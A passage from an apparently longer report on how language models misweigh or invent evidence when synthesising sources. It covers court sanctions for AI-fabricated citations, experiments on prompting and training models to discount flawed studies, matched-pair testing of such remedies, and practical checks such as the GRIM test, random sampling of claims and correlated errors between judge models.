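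All of these studies used invented patients or past images, so no one's treatment depended on the answers. The clearest example of harm in real care predates language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and the error led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting in 10%.

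### Invented cases in court

Most of the publicly documented professional failures with language models come from courts, and *Mata v. Avianca* is the best known. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lawyers at a New York firm used ChatGPT to find federal precedents for opposing the airline Avianca's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim. They said the firm's limited research subscription made such precedents hard to find. ChatGPT supplied at least six decisions that didn't exist, with quotations and internal citations.

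If the attorneys had looked up the cases before filing, they could have discovered that ChatGPT had invented them. Instead, Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The attorneys at first stood by the cases and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two attorneys and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge named in the fake opinions. He found that the attorneys had acted in bad faith, partly because they had defended the cases instead of correcting the record.

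The lawyers evidently treated ChatGPT as if it could look up cases. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), attorneys in the early cases repeatedly told courts that they hadn't known a model could invent authorities, or that they had thought it was equivalent to a legal database such as Westlaw. The database entry for *Mata* lists ten authorities as fabricated and seven as misrepresented, though the misrepresented ones received far less public attention.

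Later cases show that people sometimes keep relying on the error after it is discovered. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, summarises several of the orders.

| Case | What the lawyers did about the problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Found it before the hearing, didn't tell the court, and blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
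| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law | $110,204 over two orders |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Weren't fully forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

*Couvrette* is the most instructive case for anyone who uses a synthesis. After the fake cases were removed, the brief still contained the propositions they had supported, now without any authority. The court called this a cover-up and didn't accept it as a correction. A doctor could innocently make the same mistake by deleting a bad reference from a model's report and keeping the conclusion that depended on it.

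Paying for a specialist tool doesn't remove the risk of error. In *Farris*, a Sixth Circuit case of April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant. The court warned that errors remain possible "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026.

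### What the count of court cases measures

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of about five a day. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI and discussed this more than in passing. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. An entry may record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

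Many entries don't involve professionals. Vaquill analysed a copy of the database and found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American cases, and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in 2026 by early October. Only 117 of the lawyers' cases include a record of which tool was used. ChatGPT is the most common in those, but roughly 30 to 40 involve a product sold to lawyers.

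Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, so we can't tell from these figures what share went wrong. The increase might come from more use of AI, worse checking by the people who file, or better checking by judges and opponents. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that courts now tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully, although existing research barely describes how often the tools fail at legal work, how serious the failures are, or how easy they are to detect.

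Most of the known cases involve sources that don't exist. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton analyzed 342 American cases up to October 2025 and found invented cases or citations in 91% of them. The figure is approximate because this was a personal data project. It also partly reflects how Charlotin chooses cases for a database of hallucinations, which wouldn't be expected to include a case where a model misled a court by describing real decisions accurately but weighing them badly.

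### Real authorities used badly

A real case cited for the wrong point takes longer to catch than an invented one, which a lawyer can expose by searching for it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described how this happens with the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis. A lawyer asks whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split, and cite a decision that supposedly allows the defence under certain conditions. The link opens a real decision, but when the lawyer reads it, the cited point isn't there.

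In that example the lawyer read the case, so the error went no further and left no public record. A busier lawyer might have confirmed only that the case existed. An opponent would then have had to read the decision to find the mistake, and might not have bothered if the point seemed minor.

Even a real case with an accurate summary can be a poor basis for advice. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority supports it in the right jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings. Suppose a model finds three lower-court decisions in a client's favour and one later appeal decision against her, and reports that most courts agree with her. A lawyer who relied on that report would advise her wrongly if the appeal decision bound the court hearing her case.

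In a lawsuit, other people have a reason to look for such mistakes. Paseri and Durante (2025), in *Examining epistemological challenges of large language models in law*, describe law as a system in which an opposing party and a third party scrutinise every claim. Avianca's lawyers stood to gain by showing that the precedents were fake, and the judge had the authority to demand copies. An internal memo, a consultant's recommendation or a clinic's screening policy usually has no such opponent. Without one, even an invented source can go undetected, as bixonimania did in a peer-reviewed journal.

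The public record is therefore a poor guide to which failure is more common. The true ratio depends on how likely each kind of error is to come to light:

badly weighed ÷ invented = ratio among known cases × (chance of exposing an invented source ÷ chance of exposing bad weighing)

Known cases don't show whether badly weighed syntheses are rarer than invented sources, because nobody has measured how often each kind of error comes to light. Suppose the known cases across all professions included ten with invented sources for every one with a badly weighed synthesis. If both errors were equally likely to come to light, invented sources would be ten times as common. But if half of all invented sources came to light and only one in a hundred badly weighed syntheses did, bad weighing would be five times as common.

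The scarcity of public cases about bad weighing is little reason to think it is rare, but it isn't evidence that the problem is widespread and hidden either. Tests with known answers provide better evidence. In such tests, models have often drawn the wrong conclusion from real studies, and physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often gave up a correct answer when a genuine passage seemed to support a wrong one. Neither kind of test shows how often professionals have made harmful decisions because of a badly weighed synthesis.

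## Making the system weigh quality, and testing that it does

Professionals often accept a poor synthesis, so it makes sense to improve it before they see it. A user can instruct the model to consider the quality of its sources, a developer can train it to do so, or someone can grade each study before the model combines them. Experiments on these remedies have measured different things, and few have measured whether the final conclusion improves.

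### Telling the model to check

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions in their experiment on impossible statistics. The generic one was to "think carefully and critically evaluate all sources". The statistical one was to verify that each source's figures were consistent and to flag any that weren't. The third was a checklist. Models had to check whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded the known limit for that kind of data, and whether the method suited the study, and then give less weight to a source that failed. The researchers call the checklist unrealistic because it names the kinds of flaw they had planted.

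The table shows how the checklist changed the Source Preference Index (0 for no influence, 1 for full influence) for an analyst whom no other source supported.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |
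| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, which lowers trust in all evidence, rather than selective discernment, which lowers trust only in unsound evidence. Their conclusion fits Opus and Sonnet best, since valid statistics lost 26% and 42% of their influence on those models. But impossible statistics lost more, 58% and 70%. GPT-5.4 came close to selective discernment, with impossible statistics losing 46% of their influence and valid ones only 7%. The gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models.

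The checklist made Qwen and OLMo worse in one important respect, because they trusted impossible statistics more. They also trusted valid statistics more, so the checklist did not make them more sceptical. Perhaps a model that works through the list without finding the flaw then puts more trust in the only source that described its method, but nobody has tested this explanation.

The wording also mattered, and the generic instruction did little for any of the models. Under the statistical instruction, Opus's reliance on impossible figures fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while its reliance on valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. Sonnet's reliance on valid figures fell slightly more than its reliance on impossible ones, which is blanket scepticism. So an instruction that works well on one model can fail on another from the same company.

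These scores are averages over all three settings, and only the venture capital message contains a flaw that a reader can prove. Some of the "valid" messages have oddities that a strict checker might question. For instance, the valid venture capital interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the sample size alone would imply. So some of the drop in trust for valid statistics may be a reasonable response to the checklist.

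Polzak and colleagues tested how a more elaborate instruction affected the models' final conclusions, using their questions from Cochrane reviews. They told each model to act as a Cochrane author. For every article, the model recorded the study's design and population, graded the evidence from 1a (strongest) to 5, summarised the findings and suggested an answer. It then answered the question from these summaries.

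The five models that had done worst without this instruction improved, but several of the best got worse. The accuracy of DeepSeek V3, previously the leader, fell by nearly 20%. Models still did worse on questions where the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain, the weakness the instruction was supposed to address.

However, the instruction told the model to grade the studies and also replaced the articles with the model's own summaries. In a separate comparison, most of the weakest models improved when they received abstracts instead of full articles, one by 24.8 percentage points, while the best models usually did worse. Shorter text could therefore explain both the gains and the losses, whatever effect the grades had. The grading scale was also crude. It sorted studies mainly by type and placed "low-quality" randomised trials below good ones, but it left the model to decide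 what low quality meant.

### Training on known answers

Training can change what a model does without a special instruction. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3, the small open-weight model that had overreacted most to new results, and called the trained versions Ibis0. They had 32,000 training questions in each of three fields of biology. After each answer, the model received a reward based on the squared error that the Brier score uses:

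reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

This formula makes an honest probability the best answer. Suppose 70% of hypotheses like this one are true. A model that answers 70% loses 0.21 on average, one that answers 50% loses 0.25, and one that answers 100% loses 0.30.

The researchers also built a version that outputs its probability directly as a number instead of writing it as text, and trained it with a different formula that also rewards honesty. This classifier reached a Brier score of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.82, compared with an AUROC of 0.75 for Claude Opus 5. All the trained versions did better than a constant guess of 50% in every field, but neither commercial model did.

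The classifier was the most accurate version overall, but it wasn't the best at weighing individual results. Its updates had a slope of 0.41, where 1 means they are the right size on average. The version that wrote a probability without reasoning first had a slope of 0.89. When a supporting and a contrary result arrived together, the classifier's combined update was off by a factor of 2.6, while the two versions that wrote their answers were off by a factor of less than 1.3. A buyer who compared only overall accuracy would choose the classifier and might be surprised by how much one new study changed its estimate.

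The gains carried over poorly to new fields. Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two fields and tested them on the third. By Brier score, the classifiers kept 70% of the fully trained classifier's performance on drugs and gene activity, but only 26% on genetic variants. Their probabilities were still about the right size, but they lost much of their ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The test may also overstate how well calibrated they were, because half the hypotheses were true in every field. A model could learn to centre its answers on 50% and look well calibrated in a new field too. In a clinic where one proposal in ten is sound, centring on 50% would make it badly overconfident.

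A calibrated model could also help someone decide which evidence to look at next. In a further experiment, each system chose one result at a time to reveal. One program used Ibis0 to calculate which result would most reduce Ibis0's uncertainty. Its first choice provided about 2.5 times as much information as the best commercial model's. However, the researchers measured information with Ibis0's classifier, which favours a program designed around Ibis0's estimates. On a fairer measure, the probability given to the correct answer, the program did only slightly better than Opus 5. When the researchers asked Ibis0 directly to choose, it did no better than other models.

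This training did not teach the model to recognise badly run studies, because the questions contained none. Igoe and colleagues suggest that the same approach could be used to assess notes on method, missing detail and conflicts of interest. That would require a large collection of studies already known to be sound or unsound.

Schuster and colleagues trained a model to correct one specific fault, its habit of favouring whatever the documents repeat. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and kept one unchanged as a teacher. The other copy, the student, saw the same conflicting statements, sometimes with one repeated. Its training penalised two kinds of difference:

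penalty = 0.2 × (difference from the teacher with no repetition) + 0.8 × (difference between the student's answer with repetition and the teacher's answer without it)

The first term discourages changes to the student's other preferences, and the second trains the student to answer as though each statement had appeared once.

The researchers trained the student on newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on government offices and social media users. They also told it to consider credibility. Showing a statement with no source twice shifted the original model's preference between it and a government statement by 45.9 percentage points. After training, the shift was 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%. When neither statement was repeated, the student kept 72.5% of the original model's preference for the government statement.

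This is the clearest success among the training experiments, because the model applied the correction to kinds of source it hadn't trained on. But the researchers tested it on only one small model, in the same artificial setting as their main experiment. They acknowledge that removing the duplicates would have worked as well there. The model might also disregard genuine replication, because it has learned to disregard repeated statements. If two clinics independently find the same rate of sight loss, the second finding should count as further evidence.

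### Grading each study first

Models found impossible statistics far more often when they reviewed one claim by itself than when they read it among others. A designer could therefore have a model appraise each study separately, then pass the appraisals to the model that writes the synthesis.

*Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a system that grades medical papers this way. It first collects each paper, any related documents, such as the trial's registration and protocol, and any retraction or correction notices. Language models then extract details such as the planned sample size and the main outcome. The models must link each detail that needs interpretation to the passage it came from, or mark it as unavailable.

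Kurate scores the paper on eight aspects of quality, including statistical power, selective reporting and conflicts of interest. It gives a grade from A to F and decides whether to include the paper as evidence, exclude it or send it to a person. Having the related documents is an advantage because a model that reads only the paper can't discover, for example, that the trial registered sight loss as its main outcome but the paper reports blood sugar instead.

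Vowels and Cummins compared Kurate's extraction with experts' labels on 60 documents not used in its development. It matched the experts on 91% of items from trial protocols and 79% from published results. It did worst on some of the details an appraiser most needs, matching on 63% of confidence intervals and 57% of sample-size justifications in published results. It may be unfair to count some of the numerical mismatches as errors, since most of the passages with numbers contained several and the right one wasn't always clear.

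The comparison tests only whether Kurate finds the right facts. It does not test whether Kurate draws the right conclusion from them, which models had much more trouble doing when they rated risk of bias. It also does not show that a synthesis based on Kurate's grades is more accurate. The closest evidence on that is discouraging, because DeepSeek V3 did worse when it graded and summarised each article before answering.

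Kurate's decisions on 4,347 papers give some idea of what such grading would mean in practice.

| Decision | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Include | 225 | 5% |
| Keep, but flag for a person to review | 1,835 | 42% |
| Exclude | 2,287 | 53% |

Kurate excluded 72 of the 280 papers it had graded A, because it also checks for serious faults that rule a paper out whatever its grade. These figures may reflect poor research or an overly strict system, and only an independent appraisal of the same papers could show which. If the ophthalmologist's ten sources were sorted in the same proportions, she would have about four to review herself, and an average of only 0.5 would pass outright.

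Ordinary software is better than a language model at checking for arithmetic errors. Vowels and Cummins mention statcheck, which tests whether a reported p-value matches the other statistics reported with it, and GRIM, which tests whether a mean is possible for the sample size. If 20 patients each give a whole-number score, for example, the mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 can't be right. Such programs apply the same check however persuasive the paper sounds. But they still need the correct numbers, and if a language model extracts the wrong interval, they will raise false alarms and miss errors.

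The verdict also has to affect the synthesis. Models sometimes questioned the analyst's interval in their reasoning and then relied on the analyst anyway, so they might treat an attached warning the same way. It is safer for the software to remove a study that fails the check before the synthesis, or to limit its weight, and to list what it removed so that a person can object. A free-form critique would be no use here, because the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment criticised every valid claim too.

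### A stable answer can still be wrong

An organisation that adopts one of these remedies needs to know whether it works on its own questions. An easy first test is to ask the same question several times, changing the order of the documents and the wording of the request each time. These changes don't affect what the evidence shows, so an answer that changes with them is unreliable.

Passing the test proves much less, because a model can make the same mistake every time. If it always counts the ophthalmologist's press release, news story and blog post as separate studies, it will recommend the two-year interval in every run, whatever order the sources are in. Ten matching answers from one model, like ten studies that share a faulty method, add almost nothing to the first. Polzak and colleagues set the randomness in their models' word choice to zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible,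 and the best model still got 38% of the questions wrong.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee stability either. Of the three Ibis0 versions, the classifier was the most accurate and also the most biased toward evidence that came first. An organisation therefore has to measure accuracy and stability separately.

### Testing with matched pairs

A good system keeps its answer when nothing relevant has changed, and changes it when a study turns out to be unsound. Matched pairs test the second ability. Each pair consists of two sets of documents that are identical except for one flaw in one study.

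The ophthalmologist's clinic could start from a question that its specialists have already appraised. In the sound file, a study of 140 patients loses track of 6 of them. In the flawed file, it loses track of 60, and the clinic changes only the numbers that follow from this. A third file leaves the study out. The system reads each file separately and gives the probability that the longer interval is safe. Then:

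influence of the study = answer with the study − answer without it

For a study with evidence against the longer interval, the clinic reverses the sign, so that a positive number always means the answer moved toward the study's conclusion.

The clinic measures this influence for sound and flawed studies, first with the current system and then with the proposed remedy:

drop for flawed evidence = 1 − (flawed study's influence with the remedy ÷ its influence without it)

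loss for sound evidence = 1 − (sound study's influence with the remedy ÷ its influence without it)

A good remedy produces a large drop and a small loss. The table gives invented results for four versions of a system, in percentage points of influence. The last two columns show how far each version is, on average, from the influence the specialists think a study deserves, assumed here to be 20 points for a sound study and none for a flawed one.

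| Version | Sound study | Flawed study | Loss for sound | Drop for flawed | Average error if 10% are flawed | Average error if 50% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 20 | 18 | – | – | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Told to distrust all studies | 10 | 9 | 50% | 50% | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Given a checklist | 17 | 7 | 15% | 61% | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Studies graded first | 19 | 12 | 5% | 33% | 2.1 | 6.5 |

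Telling the system to distrust everything halves the influence of flawed studies, so a clinic that tested only files with flawed studies would think the instruction had worked. Testing files with sound studies as well shows that the system discounts those too. The best choice also depends on how common flaws are. The checklist is best if half of the studies are flawed, but if only one in ten is, the clinic should keep the current system, because each remedy does more harm by discounting sound evidence than it prevents by discounting flawed evidence.

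The errors may not be equally harmful. If trusting a flawed study does five times as much harm per point as ignoring a sound one, the checklist becomes the best choice even when only one study in ten is flawed. The clinic should set this ratio of harms before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick one that favours the product it already likes.

The same arithmetic applies to Pradhan and Goley's results for Opus. Their checklist reduced trust in impossible statistics more than the statistical instruction did, but it also reduced trust in valid ones more. If both errors are equally harmful, the checklist is better only when nearly half of such analyses are flawed.

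Details of the design can spoil the test. The flawed venture capital message contained a p-value as well as a narrower interval, while the valid one had no p-value, so a difference in the model's responses could come from either change. The clinic should alter one thing at a time. It should choose flaws that a reader can prove or that its specialists agreed on beforehand. It should also use some flawed studies that favour the longer interval and some that oppose it, because otherwise a model that always leans toward caution will appear to detect flaws.

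The study also has to matter to the answer. If nine other sources agree with it, removing it will hardly change the answer, and the test will miss a serious fault. The test works best on files in which the other evidence is evenly balanced.

The clinic needs about 70 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points in influence between the sound and flawed files, if that difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 points. Running the three files for each pair five times would take 1,050 runs for every version of the system. The runs cost little compared with the specialists' time, and several clinics could share the work of writing the pairs. Running the same pair more times reduces random variation but doesn't show how the system handles other flaws.

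Some pairs should contain flaws that the instructions don't mention. A system given a checklist that names missing patients will probably do well on pairs with that flaw, but the clinic also needs to know how it handles an unlisted one, such as outcomes measured by people who knew which patients were in which group. The clinic should set aside some pairs while it adjusts the instructions and run them only at the end. It has to rerun the test when the supplier changes the model, because the same instruction had opposite effects on different models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment.

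## Checking a synthesis before acting on it

A tested system will still give some wrong answers, and you can't tell which ones from its test score. Suppose a model sends the ophthalmologist a report of several pages that recommends the two-year interval and cites all ten sources. She still has to check the report itself, within whatever time the stakes justify.

### From the claims to the conclusion

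Clark and colleagues describe a citation as one link in a chain that runs from the question to the response, the citations, the evidence in the sources and finally the validation of that evidence. The chain can break at several points, so a source that passes one check can still fail the next.

| Step | What failure looks like | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims | One sentence contains several claims, or the conclusion needs something that the report never states | Split the sentence, and write the missing assumption down as a claim |
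| Mark the decisive ones | No single claim seems to matter because several support the same point | Mark the whole group |
| Confirm that each source exists | Nothing matches the title, or the identifier leads to a different work | Remove the source and whatever depends on it, then search for the claim afresh |
| Confirm its status | A journal has retracted it, a newer version has replaced it, or a higher court has overruled it | Find the reason and use the current version, if there is one |
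| Confirm its support | It covers different patients or a different outcome, or makes a weaker claim | Rewrite the claim to match, then ask whether it still supports the decision |
| Appraise its quality | A flaw is large enough to reverse the result | Reduce its weight or exclude it, and record why |
| Trace copies | Several sources lead back to the same data | Count them once and cite the original |
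| Search for contrary evidence | A sound study points the other way and the report omits it | Appraise it like the others and add it |
| Redo the conclusion without the weakest source | The recommendation changes | Look for better evidence, or choose an option that is easy to reverse |

A claim is anything that could be true or false by itself. "Recent studies show that the longer interval is safe for patients on newer drugs" contains at least four: the studies are recent, there is more than one, their patients took the newer drugs, and the patients came to no extra harm. A list made only from the sentences in the synthesis will miss some of the most important claims, so whoever checks the synthesis should also write down what else would have to be true for the recommendation to be right, such as that the studies ran long enough for harm to appear. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that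 both people and models had more trouble spotting missing premises than contradictions or fabrications.

To find the decisive claims, she asks of each one whether she would act differently if it were false. She also asks this about claims taken together. If three studies support the longer interval, she might keep her decision if she had to discard any one of them but not if she had to discard all three, so she should check all three.

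If a source does not exist, deleting the reference only partly corrects the error, as the lawyers in *Couvrette* discovered. If the source exists, the professional should read the relevant table or paragraph, not just the abstract. A lawyer would read the cited passage of the judgment and then look up how later courts have treated the case.

Duplicate reports of a study often have different titles, so she should compare the details. Two papers that report the same clinic, dates and number of patients probably share data. She should also search for contrary evidence in words other than the model's. A search for "safety of two-year screening" will tend to find papers that use the model's framing, while "sight loss after delayed screening" may find others. She can also look at later papers that cite the decisive studies, because critics usually cite what they criticise.

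The last step is to check how much the recommendation depends on one source. Suppose she has removed the three copies but takes the remaining seven studies at face value, with the Bayes factors used earlier. The odds in favour of the longer interval are about 77 to 1, a probability of 99%. They fall to 7.7 to 1 (88%) if she removes the conference abstract, and to 0.77 to 1 (43%) if she also removes one of the small clinic studies, so a conclusion that looked almost certain depends on two weak studies. If several sources share a doubtful method, she should remove them together. If she asks a model to redo the synthesis, she should start a new conversation with only the remaining documents, since the old one still contains the excluded text.

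### Arithmetic that takes a minute

Some errors show up in the numbers alone. The GRIM test (for granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average is possible. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, illustrate it with an invented experiment in which 28 people rate, from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The reported mean is 5.19. Every answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too:

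5.19 × 28 = 145.32

145 ÷ 28 = 5.18

146 ÷ 28 = 5.21

No total gives 5.19, so the mean is impossible. The test works only when the sample is small enough for the number of decimal places:

number of people × number of items averaged < 10^(decimal places)

A reader can check whether some reported figures are possible for the stated sample size. This check works for an average of whole-number answers to one question, reported to two decimal places, only if fewer than 100 people answered. It works on larger samples for percentages reported to one decimal place. For example, a figure of 29.1% is impossible for 847 people, because 246 of them would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

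Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. They could test 71, and 36 of those contained at least one inconsistent mean. They asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems and received enough data or detail to check nine, all of which had reporting errors. The causes were mostly mundane, such as a wrong sample size or a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. So a failed test is a good reason to write to a study's authors, but it doesn't reveal the true mean or show that anyone invented data.

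A failed test can also be the checker's mistake. In one of the nine cases, Brown and Heathers had mistaken a score combining several questions for a single question. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint, describes a public dispute over the same point. A critic reported impossible means in experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which meant that some of those means were possible.

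Suppose an eye study of 40 patients reports that they read an average of 78.36 letters on a chart. If the researchers tested one eye per patient, that mean is impossible, because a total of 3,134 letters would give 78.35 and 3,135 would give 78.38. If they tested both eyes, there are 80 measurements, and a total of 6,269 letters gives 78.36. An ophthalmologist has to find out whether they tested one eye or both before she rejects the study.

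The test also doesn't apply to measurements that can take fractional values, such as age calculated from a date of birth. Patients missing from a measurement reduce the sample size for its mean. A dropped zero can also matter. With 16 patients, 3.4 is possible as a mean rounded to one decimal place, but 3.40 is not possible as a mean rounded to two.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a mean is correct. If means are reported to two decimal places, a mistyped mean from a sample of 75 people has about a 75% chance of passing. With more than 100 people, practically every mean passes.

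Besides checking whether a confidence interval is too narrow for its sample, readers can check whether a ratio fits its interval. The ratio should usually be close to the square root of the product of the interval's two limits. The school isolation trial that DeepSeek V3 misread reported a ratio of 0.96 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, and √(0.75 × 1.22) is 0.96, so the figures agree. The interval also includes 1, which means no difference, so a p-value below 0.05 would need explaining. Some valid statistical methods produce lopsided intervals or calculate the p-value separately, so a mismatch is a reason to check the methods section.

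Statcheck is software that can test p-values in bulk. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) reports that it works only when a paper presents its results in the strict format of the American Psychological Association. If statcheck finds no errors in a medical paper, that may be because it found no results it could test.

### How many claims to check

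The ophthalmologist's report is short enough to check in full. A consultant may get a report with 400 claims, which could take weeks to check. She can check a random sample instead, which works well for some purposes and badly for others.

If 5% of the claims were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 59 would contain no errors is:

0.95^59 = 4.8%

If a reader checks 59 claims and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. Checking 58 falls just short, because if 5% of claims were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 5.1%. When a check finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives a quick approximation of this upper limit on the error rate.

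That result still allows almost 20 wrong claims in the report. It also gives little protection against a single disastrous error. If exactly one of the 400 claims contains such an error, perhaps a wrong figure for the debt a client is about to take on, the chance that the sample includes that claim is 59/400, or about 15%.

| Claims checked, no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Chance of including one particular claim out of 400 |
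|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 25% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 50% |

She would have to check 380 of the 400 claims for a 95% chance of finding the fatal one. Working out which claims could be fatal and checking all of those takes much less work. If there are 12, she checks all 12, then checks a random sample of the other 388 to judge the report's general quality.

The sample has to be random, because the first 59 claims would mostly come from the introduction and unsupported statements tend to cluster. She can number the claims and use a spreadsheet to pick 59 at random. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error in the sample. If she catches only four in five, finding no errors in 59 claims puts the error rate below about 6%.

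If she finds one wrong claim among the 59, the upper limit on the error rate rises to nearly 8%. To allow for one error and keep the limit at 5%, she would have had to plan on checking 93 claims. She should find out what kind of error it is. If it is a mix-up between millions and billions, she should check every amount of money in the report. If it came from a bad source, she should check every other claim based on that source.

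### What a second model catches

Another model can do some of this checking quickly. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,615 judgements about research reports. Each model read a report and decided whether it met one specific requirement, such as stating a certain fact. A model's score was the average of its accuracy on requirements the report met and its accuracy on those the report didn't meet. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7%, compared with a human reference score of 94.5%, and several other leading models scored about 91 to 92%.

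A good model can be about as reliable as a person at checking whether a document meets a clearly stated requirement, which is useful for confirming that page 4 of a paper contains the number the report attributes to it. But Peng and colleagues removed requirements that depended on missing information or subjective preference, and judging how much a flawed study should count is much less clear-cut.

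Models do worse when nobody tells them what to look for. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 computer programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written and that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different company's model. A cheaper model from a third company was no better than the original model checking its own work.

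Song's study has a single author, and he excluded some sessions because their records were unreliable. But even the mixed pair of models missed more than 40% of the errors, so a document may still contain errors when two models have reviewed it and found none.

The wording of the request matters most for omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* reports that model checkers found 31% of missing steps in an argument with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error. The false-alarm rate on sound arguments was 20% with both prompts. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions found 90% of missing steps but raised the false-alarm rate to 50%. If 10 of 100 passages had something missing, checkers would flag about 26 passages with the list of error types, eight of them correctly, and 54 with the omissions prompt, nine of them correctly. The ophthalmologist might accept 27 extra false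 alarms to find one more omission in a short list of decisive claims, but not in a 400-claim report.

### Why agreement between models proves little

When two models reach the same conclusion, how much the second confirms the first depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

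Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same tendency in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to pick the better of two responses, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

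number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For these three, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The figure measures how much independent information the votes contain. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

The same correlation shows what one extra opinion is worth. Suppose two models each get 8% of two-option questions wrong. The chance that both are wrong is:

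0.08² + correlation × 0.08 × 0.92

| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second model repeats a mistake by the first | 8% | 60% |
| Chance that the first model is right, if they agree | 99% | 95% |
| Chance that the first model is right, if they disagree | 50% | 50% |

With the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, agreement from the second model raises confidence in a claim only from 92% to 95%, while disagreement lowers it to 50%. The second model is therefore much more useful for finding claims to investigate than for approving the rest.

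The same problem occurs with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access. On the multiple-choice questions, the models' combined vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A lawyer who followed the majority would therefore have done worse than one who knew which model was best. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

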